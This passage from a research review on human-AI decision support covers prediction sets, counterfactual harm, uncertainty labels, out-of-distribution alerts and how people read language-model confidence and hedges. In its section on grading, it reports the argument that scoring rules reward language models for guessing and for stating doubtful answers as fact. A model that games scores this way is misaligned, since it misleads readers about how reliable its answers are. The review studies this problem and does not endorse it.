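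To explain the difference, the researchers examined people's answers under the lenient rule. People chose a wrong label when the set contained the right one more often than they chose the right label when the set omitted it. This explains the result only in part, because some of those wrong labels were in the set, and a strict rule would also have allowed them. The classifier was also more accurate than the people, who probably had little information about the images that the classifier lacked. A strict rule would do more harm to a doctor who learns from a patient's history that a diagnosis outside the set is likely.

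Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also developed a faster way to find the best coverage level. With 120 calibration images, there are 120 possible thresholds, and testing each separately would take many answers. Their method assumes that a person who finds the right label in a long set would also find it in a shorter set that still contains it. Researchers can then use one answer at the middle threshold to infer the result at about half of the others, so about seven answers can provide a result for every threshold. Nobody can verify this assumption for an individual, because a person can't answer the same question for the first time twice. But on average, people were more accurate with shorter sets that contained the right label, except on very easy images.

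Even the best coverage level may not give the most useful sets. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* that conformal sets generally don't give people the highest possible accuracy. One likely reason is that coverage doesn't account for which labels people confuse. Adding a label that people easily mistake for the correct one can cause an error, while adding an obviously wrong one does little harm. Finding the best sets is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always do it unless P = NP. De Toni and colleagues developed a faster approximate method that outperformed conformal prediction in simulations based partly on real people's answers.

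The same approach can work for a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about containing a wildfire. Players with AI support could act at each step only on burning areas that the AI had scored close enough to its top choice. These sets of allowed areas have no coverage guarantee, so the researchers used players' results to choose the cutoff. Players with this support scored about 30% better than players without AI and just over 2% better than the AI alone. This is complementary performance, but most of the improvement over unaided play came from the AI.

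### Harm to people who would have been right alone

A strict rule that people must choose from the prediction set can raise average accuracy but make some decisions worse. If a doctor would have recognised a rare disease but the set leaves it out, the rule forces the doctor to make an error. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) use the term "counterfactual harm" for cases in which a person who is right alone would have been wrong with the system.

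Suppose that people working alone get 760 of 1,000 cases right, and the sets would leave out the right answer in 50 cases, including 20 that people got right:

| | Set contains right answer | Set leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 740 | 20 | 760 |
| Wrong alone | 210 | 30 | 240 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

If removing wrong options never turns a right choice into a wrong one, the harm is limited to the 20 cases (2% of the total) in which a person was right and the set left out the correct answer. If the sets also corrected 100 of the 240 errors, accuracy would rise from 76% to 84%. Developers can estimate the harm from records of people working alone, before anyone uses the system.

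Experiments can check a weaker assumption, that shorter sets containing the right answer don't lower people's chance of success on average. Under this assumption, some people might switch from right to wrong, as long as at least as many switch from wrong to right. At most 210 people can switch from wrong to right, so the harm could be anywhere from 2% to 23%. Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between the two limits was often large in practice too, so the weaker assumption may not reassure a clinic much.

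Researchers developed a method that chooses thresholds for prediction sets to keep average harm below a chosen limit, and tested it on data from two experiments with noisy images. Every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. With a limit of 1%, the method excluded the most accurate systems. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but a clinic might accept some new minor errors in exchange for correcting many existing ones, but tolerate far fewer newly missed melanomas.

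### Trials with clinicians

Most of these experiments used online participants and tasks that needed no special training. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (2025), Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues studied 62 cardiologists reading electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group received a single suggested diagnosis and the other a set of possible diagnoses. The AI was simulated, so the study tested the format of the advice, not the reliability of a working system.

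Cardiologists who saw prediction sets were significantly more accurate. The benefit was 0.53 standard deviations in complex cases and 0.67 among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. Adding a written explanation of the advice also improved accuracy, by 0.62 standard deviations. A set can contain the right diagnosis when a single suggestion would be wrong, so some of the benefit may come from the extra alternatives rather than from the set's length as a signal of uncertainty.

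Lists of possible diagnoses from a working AI have also helped clinicians. Straitouri and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Jain and colleagues tested a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions from photographs and patient history. The tool improved doctors' and nurses' diagnoses in about one in every 8 to 10 cases.

A 2026 experiment with radiologists compared formats for advice from a language model. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues collected 2,020 assessments of patient cases with images. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, which apparently describes the same experiment, reports that the model, GPT-4, was right 75% of the time when it gave a standard answer. When it listed five diagnoses, the first was right 65% of the time and the list contained the right one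 80% of the time. Because the list always had five entries, its length, unlike that of a conformal set, couldn't show radiologists which cases were uncertain.

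## Experiments on the reasons for uncertainty and on unfamiliar inputs

A percentage or a prediction set doesn't show why an AI is uncertain, but a doctor may need to know the reason before choosing the next step. Some experiments have therefore told people the reason for the uncertainty. Others have given people cases unlike the AI's training data, with or without a warning.

### Measuring reliance on a number

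The experiments on reasons ask people to predict a number, such as a house price, so researchers can't simply count how often people accept the AI's answer. Instead, they record a first estimate, show the advice and let the person revise. The usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a house costs $300,000, sees the AI's estimate of $400,000, and settles on $350,000. The weight of advice is 50,000 / 100,000 = 0.5. Someone who keeps the first guess scores 0, and someone who adopts the AI's estimate scores 1.

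The measure doesn't show whether relying on the advice was wise. If the house is worth $320,000, the revision increased the error from $20,000 to $30,000.

### Calling the uncertainty randomness or lack of knowledge

In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) used this measure in two experiments with 80 people each. In the first, participants estimated the prices of 12 American houses from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the typical income in the area. A simulated AI then gave an estimate as a range. The range extended between 3% and 90% to either side of its midpoint, which the researchers treated as the advice.

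The researchers told half the participants that the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric uncertainty) and the other half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic uncertainty). A tutorial explained where the uncertainty came from and what could reduce it, and participants had to pass a test on the tutorial to continue.

Reliance fell as the uncertainty rose (p < 0.001). The label made no significant difference to the level of reliance (p = 0.95) or to how fast it fell (p = 0.08). The estimated fall was about 50% steeper when the label was lack of knowledge, and the researchers treat this as a finding in their conclusion. But the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from about twice as steep to slightly less steep. The experiment therefore neither shows nor rules out a large effect of the label.

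Participants also had no good reason to treat the two labels differently. The researchers shifted the middle of each range away from the true price by 0.75 times the stated uncertainty, whichever label it had. The advice was therefore 15% too high or too low at 20% uncertainty, and 45% at 60%. An ideal user would have used the width of the range and ignored the label, which is roughly what the participants did.

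### Showing both components

In the second experiment, everyone saw a range for each of 16 apartments. Half the participants also saw two ratings, one for randomness and one for lack of knowledge, each from "very low" to "very high". Every combination of the two ratings appeared once.

The average weight of advice was 0.48 for people who saw only the range and 0.45 for people who also saw the ratings, not a significant difference (p = 0.315). For the people who saw the ratings, the next table gives the estimated change in weight of advice, compared with a rating of "very low", when their first guess was outside the range.

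| Rating | Randomness | Lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| High | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Very high | −0.27 | −0.24 |

Reliance fell as each rating rose, and the two columns did not differ significantly at any level. When both ratings were very low, the average weight of advice was 0.88. When both were very high, it was 0.18, and at least half of the answers ignored the advice completely. In this table, randomness reduced reliance slightly more, which is the opposite of the trend in the first experiment.

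The ratings did seem to affect how people treated the most doubtful advice. When either component was high or very high, people who saw the ratings rejected the advice more often than people who saw only the range. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was significant for randomness (p = 0.026) and just short of significant for lack of knowledge (p = 0.053). Holstein and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. They did not test whether the extra rejections improved the estimates.

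With 40 people in each group, the comparison of averages had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large difference, of about 0.6 standard deviations. The uncertainty display that Marusich and colleagues tested raised accuracy by 0.27 standard deviations, and this comparison could easily have missed a benefit or harm of that size.

A real system might give people even less useful information. The simulated AI produced every combination of ratings equally often, but most existing methods give highly correlated estimates of the two components, so people would rarely see one rated very high and the other very low. Holstein and colleagues add that a real model's estimate of randomness may become unreliable on cases unlike its training data.

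### When a wide range seems to confirm a guess

In both experiments, people moved much less towards the AI's estimate when their first guess already lay inside the range. This is understandable, since such a guess doesn't contradict the AI. But a wider range contains more guesses, so a less certain AI will seem to agree with people more often.

For the person who guessed $300,000 when the AI estimated $400,000, 10% uncertainty gives a range of $360,000 to $440,000, which shows that the guess is too low according to the AI. With 50% uncertainty, the range is $200,000 to $600,000, so the guess appears to be confirmed even though the AI has provided less information. In the first experiment, the estimated weight of advice for guesses inside the range was about 0.3 and hardly changed as the range widened.

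A low weight of advice can therefore mean that people reject the advice, or that they accept the AI's range and see no need to change their estimate because it already falls within it. For example, a hospital planner who expects a patient to stay 7 days might feel reassured by a range of 6 to 14 days, even though the AI's central estimate is 10. Holstein and colleagues suggest that a display could point out the difference between the person's estimate and the AI's, especially when the range is wide.

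### An experiment in which the reason mattered

*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) did find a difference between uncertainty from randomness and uncertainty from lack of knowledge. In the experiment, 240 people predicted health insurance costs with the help of an AI. Showing either kind of uncertainty reduced their reliance on the AI's predictions, and showing uncertainty from randomness reduced it more. People were also modestly more satisfied with the system when it showed uncertainty.

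Asrzad, Tripathi and Li had earlier reported results on trust, apparently from the same experiment, in *Layers of Uncertainty* (2025). High uncertainty of either kind lowered trust, while low uncertainty raised it above the level for predictions alone. Randomness again had the stronger effect.

This experiment may have detected a difference because its sample was larger, but the task may matter too. People who learn that costs are partly random may decide that the AI's predictions can't be much better than their own, whereas an AI with gaps in its training data might still make better predictions than a layperson.

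If people generally react this way, the label could lead them to discount the AI's estimates in the wrong cases. When only randomness remains, the AI's estimate may be the best one available, and a person who moves away from it will usually do worse. When the AI lacks knowledge, its estimate may be far off, and someone with relevant experience could improve on it. Developers would then want people to discount estimates more when the AI lacks knowledge, but Asrzad and colleagues found that people discounted them more when the uncertainty was labeled as randomness.

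In these experiments, people consistently relied less on advice when its stated uncertainty was higher. Their reaction to the source of the uncertainty either was too small to detect or differed between tasks.

### Reasons that call for different actions

In the house-price experiments, participants could respond to uncertainty only by changing how much they adjusted their estimate. They couldn't ask for another opinion, collect more information or refuse to give a price. The experiments therefore did not test the theoretical reason for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, which is that they call for different next steps.

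Clinicians say they would take different steps depending on why an AI is uncertain. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs. The survey described an AI that normally prescribes by itself but passes doubtful cases to a clinician. In one scenario the case was ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty), and in the other the AI lacked experience of such cases (epistemic uncertainty). The survey did not use these technical terms.

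| What the AI should show the clinician | Ambiguous case | Unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence scores | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's data without a recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

About 60% said the two scenarios required fundamentally different approaches, while 23% would have handled both the same way. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system. They were also predicting their own behaviour, and clinicians who say they want no recommendation might still do better with one. An experiment could settle this by letting clinicians choose among actions such as ordering a test or consulting a colleague, and scoring the results.

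LaRocco and colleagues argue for withholding the recommendation in unfamiliar cases because people tend to defer to AI advice even when it is wrong. Withholding it would protect people only if the system could detect those cases. If the system misclassified an unfamiliar case as ambiguous, the clinician would see a list of options that might all be wrong.

### How people treat unfamiliar cases without a warning

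People might not need a warning if they already relied less on an AI when a case was unlike its training data, or out-of-distribution (OOD). Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* with three datasets. Two were for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and the third was for guessing a person's profession from a short biography. A researcher can create OOD cases by, for example, training the AI on older defendants and testing it on younger ones.

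People assisted by the AI tended to do worse than the AI alone on familiar cases in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, and the assisted people occasionally did slightly better than the AI in the reoffending tasks.

A smaller accuracy gap between an AI and the people it assists doesn't mean better decisions, because the AI itself usually gets worse on out-of-distribution (OOD) cases. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of familiar cases and assisted people on 65%, while on OOD cases the figures are 60% and 59%. The gap has shrunk from 5 points to 1, but people are making more mistakes. They have more room to help on the OOD cases, but they still do slightly worse than the AI alone.

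In the reoffending tasks, people followed wrong predictions less often on OOD cases than on familiar ones, but in the profession task they agreed with the AI more on OOD cases. Liu and colleagues also let some participants change the details of a case and see how the prediction changed. These interactive explanations made people rate the AI's help as more useful in the reoffending tasks, but did not improve their decisions. People who used them were more likely to fixate on features such as age and race.

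In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin tested how people rely on a model when its inputs no longer resemble the training data. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) reports that people relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse. One possible explanation is that unusual cases make people less sure of their own answers, so they rely more on the AI.

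These results conflict on whether people become more or less cautious. Which of the two happens probably depends on how easily people can see that a case is unusual.

Another problem arises when familiar and unfamiliar cases are mixed. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied people who adjust an AI's numerical predictions. Suppose the AI's predictions are 10 units too low on ordinary cases and 40 units too low on outliers, the researchers' term for cases that the training data don't represent. Someone who adds 25 to every prediction will be 15 units off every time.

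The participants made this kind of mistake, correcting the two kinds of case too similarly. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those of people who saw only ordinary cases or only outliers. People could therefore handle either kind of case fairly well by itself, but had trouble telling which correction each case required.

### Warnings that improved decisions

In a second experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues added a warning when the values describing a case were outliers, and an endorsement when they were typical of the training data. The warning reduced the average distance from the best prediction by 35%, the endorsement by 28%, and both together by 49%.

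If we set the average error of people who see only one kind of case at 100, the average error of people who saw mixed cases in the first experiment was 243 to 276. A 49% reduction would lower this to about 124 to 141, so the messages would remove most of the extra error but not all of it. This calculation is rough and combines two separate experiments. In a third experiment, the messages still worked when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data.

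This is the best evidence that a signal of unfamiliarity can improve decisions. But the signal was unusually reliable, because a developer can compare a handful of numbers with the range of the training data. There is no such simple check for photographs, so an alarm for them has to rely on the error-prone detectors described earlier.

Telling people about an AI's training data may not be enough without also flagging the unfamiliar case itself. *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Radensky, Burson and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Suresh and colleagues that gave people information about the training data. When the input was an abnormal image, they were less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but they were no more accurate. They may also have rejected correct recommendations, or replaced the AI's wrong answers with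 their own wrong answers.

### What doctors and patients made of the alerts

Radensky and colleagues showed alerts to four radiologists and four other physicians who were checking chest X-rays for pneumonia. The AI had learned from adult X-rays, and an alert appeared on some images that looked like those of children. The researchers picked these images by hand, without using a detector.

All four non-radiologists wanted such alerts in a future system, but only one of the four radiologists did. Four of the eight said an alert had led them to disregard the AI's suggestion. One physician thought it useful to know that the AI's training data included few children. Another considered the alerts a nuisance, and a third thought the confidence score was sufficient. A longer version of the alert, with examples of typical training images, was generally unhelpful.

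The same researchers then ran a larger test with 33 radiologists, but it covered only alerts for very high or very low confidence. These alerts had no significant effect on accuracy. The radiologists had little room to improve, since on average they were already right on seven of the eight relevant X-rays before seeing the AI's advice.

In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) showed 192 members of the public results from health apps that analyse skin photographs, lung sounds or movement. Some results came with a score from a real detector, which rated from 0 to 100 how closely the input resembled the training data.

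High scores raised trust in the result and low scores lowered it. The effect on trust was medium (r = 0.39, where 0 means no effect), while the effect on willingness to make a medical decision was smaller (r = 0.18). Participants also learned something about which inputs the model could handle. When they had to pick these out from five new examples, their choices overlapped fairly well with the right ones, especially for images. This could help people take better photographs.

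The scenarios were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues did not measure whether people's decisions were correct. They also called the number a "confidence score", although it measured familiarity. A user who sees 95 may well think it means a 95% chance that the diagnosis is correct.

In the study's own detector tests, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 74% on a related collection of skin photographs, but the better of the two detectors flagged only 26% of the photographs as unfamiliar. Under the study's scoring rule, the other 74% of the photographs would have received scores of 90 or more. The display would have encouraged people to trust the classifier on photographs where it was much less accurate than usual.

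### The missing test of a realistic alarm

As of late 2026, only DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues appear to have shown people a working alarm for unfamiliar inputs and scored the resulting decisions. No published trial seems to have tested a detector for images, sounds or text this way when the detector itself makes mistakes. The trial by Zhang and colleagues with corrupted photographs comes close, but it tested prediction sets, which don't indicate that an image is unfamiliar.

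The detector's mistakes could change the result. People may learn to ignore false alarms, and missed detections could also mislead them. *StyleGAN2-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Imaging* (2023), which is about software that outlines structures in medical scans, warns that a clinician may assume the software's outline is correct if the detector fails to flag an unfamiliar scan. An explicit endorsement, which helped in the experiment with outliers, might increase this risk.

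People who obey every flag could even make more errors than people who have no alarm. In the earlier example of a clinic with 10,000 inputs, the detector raised 590 flags, of which 95 were correct. Suppose that the flagged inputs are all skin lesions and that doctors ignore the AI whenever they see a flag:

| Flagged cases | Errors if the doctor follows the AI | Errors if the doctor decides alone |
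|---|---|---|
| 95 diseases absent from the training data | 95 | 70 |
| 495 familiar diseases | 37 | 99 |
| Total | 132 | 169 |

The table assumes that the AI errs on 7.4% of the familiar cases and on every new disease, and that doctors working alone err on 20% of the familiar cases. For the doctors' success rate on new diseases, it uses the 26% achieved by the dermatologists in Combalia and colleagues' study. Under these assumptions, the flags would add 37 errors. If the doctors' error rate on the familiar cases were below about 12%, the flags would reduce errors instead. A real detector may also flag the familiar cases on which the AI is weakest, which would make its false alarms less harmful. Doctors might also respond to a flag by looking more carefully instead of ignoring the AI, but finding out would require a trial.

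Such trials are hard to run at realistic rates. If 1 input in 100 is unfamiliar, a participant who judges 60 cases has a 45% chance of seeing at least one. Researchers therefore include many more unfamiliar inputs, as Radensky and colleagues did, but this makes alarms right more often, and people may then take them more seriously. A convincing trial would need long sessions or many participants, and its results would have to include decisions on missed unfamiliar inputs and false alarms as well as on correct flags.

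### Deciding in advance where to trust a model

An alarm requires a person to react to one case at a time. Lai and colleagues tested an alternative they call conditional delegation, in which people look at how a model behaves before anyone uses it and write rules for the kinds of cases it may act on.

The example was a model that detects toxic comments on social media. A moderator searches for a keyword and reads the comments that contain it, along with the model's predictions. If the predictions look reliable, the moderator adds the keyword to a list. In use, the system reports a comment only if it contains a listed keyword and the model classifies it as toxic.

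The aim is to raise precision, the share of reported comments that are toxic. Suppose a model reports 100 comments, of which 60 are toxic. With a list of keywords, it might report only 40, of which 34 are toxic. Precision rises from 60% to 85%, but the system misses 26 toxic comments that it caught before. Lai and colleagues accept such misses because moderators are often volunteers with limited time. A clinic could not accept missed melanomas, so it would have to send every case outside the rules to a doctor.

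In an experiment with 240 online workers, the participants' rules improved precision over the model alone. When the model was trained on comments from the same community, combining it with the rules worked better than using either the model or the keywords alone, a result called complementary performance. Explanations of the model's predictions helped participants find good rules more efficiently.

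Others worked with a model trained on different data, as a moderation team might if it adopted an existing product. Their rules improved this model too, but the combination still did worse than the keywords alone. Lai and colleagues had expected reliable regions to be harder to find for such a model, because it behaves more erratically on unfamiliar data.

The rules also depend on people describing the cases in advance. For comments, they can do this with keywords. A skin clinic might use the patient's age, the part of the body or the camera, which it knows before the model makes a prediction. But a rare disease can appear in a patient of any age and in a photograph from any camera, so the clinic couldn't write a rule to keep it away from the model.

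## Experiments on uncertainty in language-model answers

Keyword rules and skin classifiers each perform a fixed task. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, accepts almost any question and answers in free prose. People reading its answers also need to know which to accept, but the percentages, prediction sets and unfamiliarity scores described so far don't apply directly to such text.

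### Why generated text needs its own methods

Unlike a skin classifier with eight possible diagnoses, a language model divides its probability among all the texts it could write, and many of these mean the same thing. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives 40% to "Canberra", 30% to "It's Canberra" and 20% to "The capital is Canberra". The right answer has a probability of at least 90%, but no single wording has more than 40%.

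One response can also contain several claims. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a medical answer in which the model is highly confident about general facts but uncertain about a detail on listeria. A single score for the whole answer can't show the reader which claim to check.

Unfamiliar questions are also hard to define. The developer of a skin classifier can compare a new photograph with the training photographs, but the training text of a large language model covers much of the web, so almost any question resembles something in it. That resemblance may mean little, because the text might include thousands of pages about a disease but only one sentence, possibly wrong, about the drug dose a doctor needs. The three main groups of methods that Villavicencio and colleagues list all estimate confidence in the answer, and none measures how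 unusual the question is.

### Four ways to estimate confidence

Language models build text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text, but this product tends to shrink as the text gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each give 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. Developers therefore often average the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives 90% in this example when converted back to a probability.

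A low token probability may mean only that a synonym would have done as well. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, point out that users probably want to know instead how likely the answer is to be correct. For multiple-choice questions, developers can get closer to this by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D. For short answers, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

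Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. It is available even from products that hide their token probabilities. But the model generates it in the same way as the answer, so only tests can show whether it tracks the model's accuracy.

A developer can also ask the same question several times, let the model choose randomly among likely tokens, and measure how far the answers agree. Comparing the wordings directly would count "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping the answers by meaning, for example by using another model to check whether two answers imply each other. Here are ten sampled answers to the question about Australia:

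| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra"; "It's Canberra"; "The capital is Canberra"; "Canberra is the capital"; "That would be Canberra"; "Canberra, not Sydney" | 0.6 |
| Sydney | "Sydney"; "It's Sydney"; "The capital is Sydney" | 0.3 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" | 0.1 |

The entropy formula given earlier, applied to the three shares, gives

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits

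If we counted the ten wordings as ten different answers, the entropy would be log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If all ten meant Canberra, this entropy would stay the same, but the semantic entropy would fall to 0.

Semantic entropy measures how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are true. A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" all ten times also has a semantic entropy of 0, just as the networks in an ensemble don't disagree when they all make the same mistake. When a question is ambiguous, such as the earlier one about a film's release date, the sampled answers may differ and raise the semantic entropy even though the model could give the right date for each country.

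### How well confidence matches accuracy

Language models can be fairly well calibrated on average and still give little help in finding the wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects results on the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and most methods and models score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task in a 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues, and GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions.

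When scores are at this level, removing errors means withholding many right answers too. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a model answers 25% of questions wrongly, and its developer wants to withhold doubtful answers until only 5% of those users receive are wrong. The model would have to withhold more than half of its right answers. For every 100 questions, users would receive fewer than 38 right answers and about two wrong ones.

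*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* tested newer models on a harder task, and they did worse. A person who could see a target pattern described puzzle pieces to an AI, which had to pick each one out of 24 similar pieces. GPT-4.1 chose the right piece 53% of the time. The researchers compared its token probabilities, before and after temperature scaling, with the confidence it stated when asked to divide 100% among the pieces.

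| Signal from GPT-4.1 | Average confidence | Calibration error | Chance that a right choice gets more confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Token probabilities after scaling | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The differences in the last column are not significant. As with image classifiers, temperature scaling corrected the percentages without making it easier to find the errors.

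The researchers also tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When instructions became vaguer, all three models made more errors and spread their stated confidence more widely, as they should. But when the researchers added pieces that closely resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the stated uncertainty barely changed. The models often became almost as confident in a single look-alike as they had been in the right piece. A warning based on stated uncertainty would catch unclear questions but miss cases where a model confuses two similar answers.

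A model can also respond to an ambiguous instruction by asking for clarification, but these models rarely did. GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked about twice as often when the AI in the original recordings had chosen the wrong piece, so its questions were at least partly well targeted. The puzzle was a demanding visual task, and models released since may do better.

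### Whether grading teaches models to guess

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of grading language models teaches them to be overconfident. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", a model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore get models that guess.

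A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a wrong answer costs c points, a model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p)c

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, when it is more than 75% likely.

The argument fits the finding in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that most leading models decline few questions and make many false statements. A penalty under new grading rules can make a model decline more questions. But the same paper's example of withheld answers shows that users will lose many right answers unless the model also gets better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

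Steyvers and colleagues suggest two other causes of overconfident prose. First, developers adjust models towards the answers that human raters prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Second, a model that has already written an answer may produce whatever text best fits that answer, which leads to an assertive explanation. If either suggestion is right, changing the tests would solve only part of the problem.

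A model can also guess even when its internal confidence is accurate. It can give an answer a probability of 30% and still state it as fact, so the reader doesn't learn of the doubt.

### What readers infer from ordinary prose

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of this information is lost. In their first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They didn't see the model's internal confidence. The table shows how often a right answer received a higher probability than a wrong one.

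| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models. These models are old, but the comparison shows that readers may never see a useful internal signal.

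In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The phrases changed people's estimates as intended. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

To simulate a system whose wording matches its internal confidence, the researchers then kept only the cases in which the two happened to agree. In these cases, readers' estimates separated right from wrong answers better and were closer to the models' real accuracy. The wording therefore helped people judge the answers instead of just lowering their confidence in all of them.

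However, the matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Like the participants in the income experiment described earlier, they could recognise a doubtful answer, but most lacked the knowledge to replace it with a better one. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

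Developers who match wording to confidence must also choose the phrases with care. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings, in a simulated trivia task:

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
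| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The rates at which people relied on answers phrased with "pretty sure" and "quite sure" differ by 40 percentage points, although a model might use the two phrases interchangeably. All the percentages are multiples of 4, so each may be based on only about 25 responses. Even the neutral "I would answer it's" led most people to rely on the answer, so a system that hedges only occasionally may seem to endorse everything else it writes.

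### Hedges that led people to check

Kim and colleagues tested hedged wording with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use the internet. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the questions. In two of them, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

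| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Because the AI was right half the time, accuracy also shows how well people separated right answers from wrong ones:

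accuracy = 50% + ½ × (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

By this formula, the gap between the two shares grew from about 28 points without hedges to about 46 points with first-person hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also attributed the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers.

The result is surprising because the researchers had placed the hedges at random, so they were as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one. The hedges probably helped by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, 34% of people reported doing their own internet search for hedged answers, compared with 23% for unhedged ones. Their accuracy was about the same on both kinds of answer, so the hedges may have made them more careful with both.

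The impersonal hedges had weaker, non-significant effects, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the impersonal and first-person hedges. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites this experiment for the claim, mentioned at the start, that hedging did not improve accuracy. This is true only of the impersonal hedges, since the first-person hedges did improve accuracy.

The hedges mostly recovered accuracy that people had lost by using the AI. People without the AI were the most accurate group, and 93% of them reported doing their own searches, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. The AI was wrong half the time, far more often than current systems, so a better one might have raised accuracy instead of lowering it. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

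### Hedges that people could not check

The puzzle researchers also tested hedges on 210 people, who read recorded exchanges between a person and GPT-4.1. After each move, participants decided whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Most couldn't see the piece the AI had placed. Some saw the AI's original message, and others saw it with a precise description of the piece, with or without a hedge.

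| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 1 |
| Message with description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 22 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37 |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's stated uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 35 |

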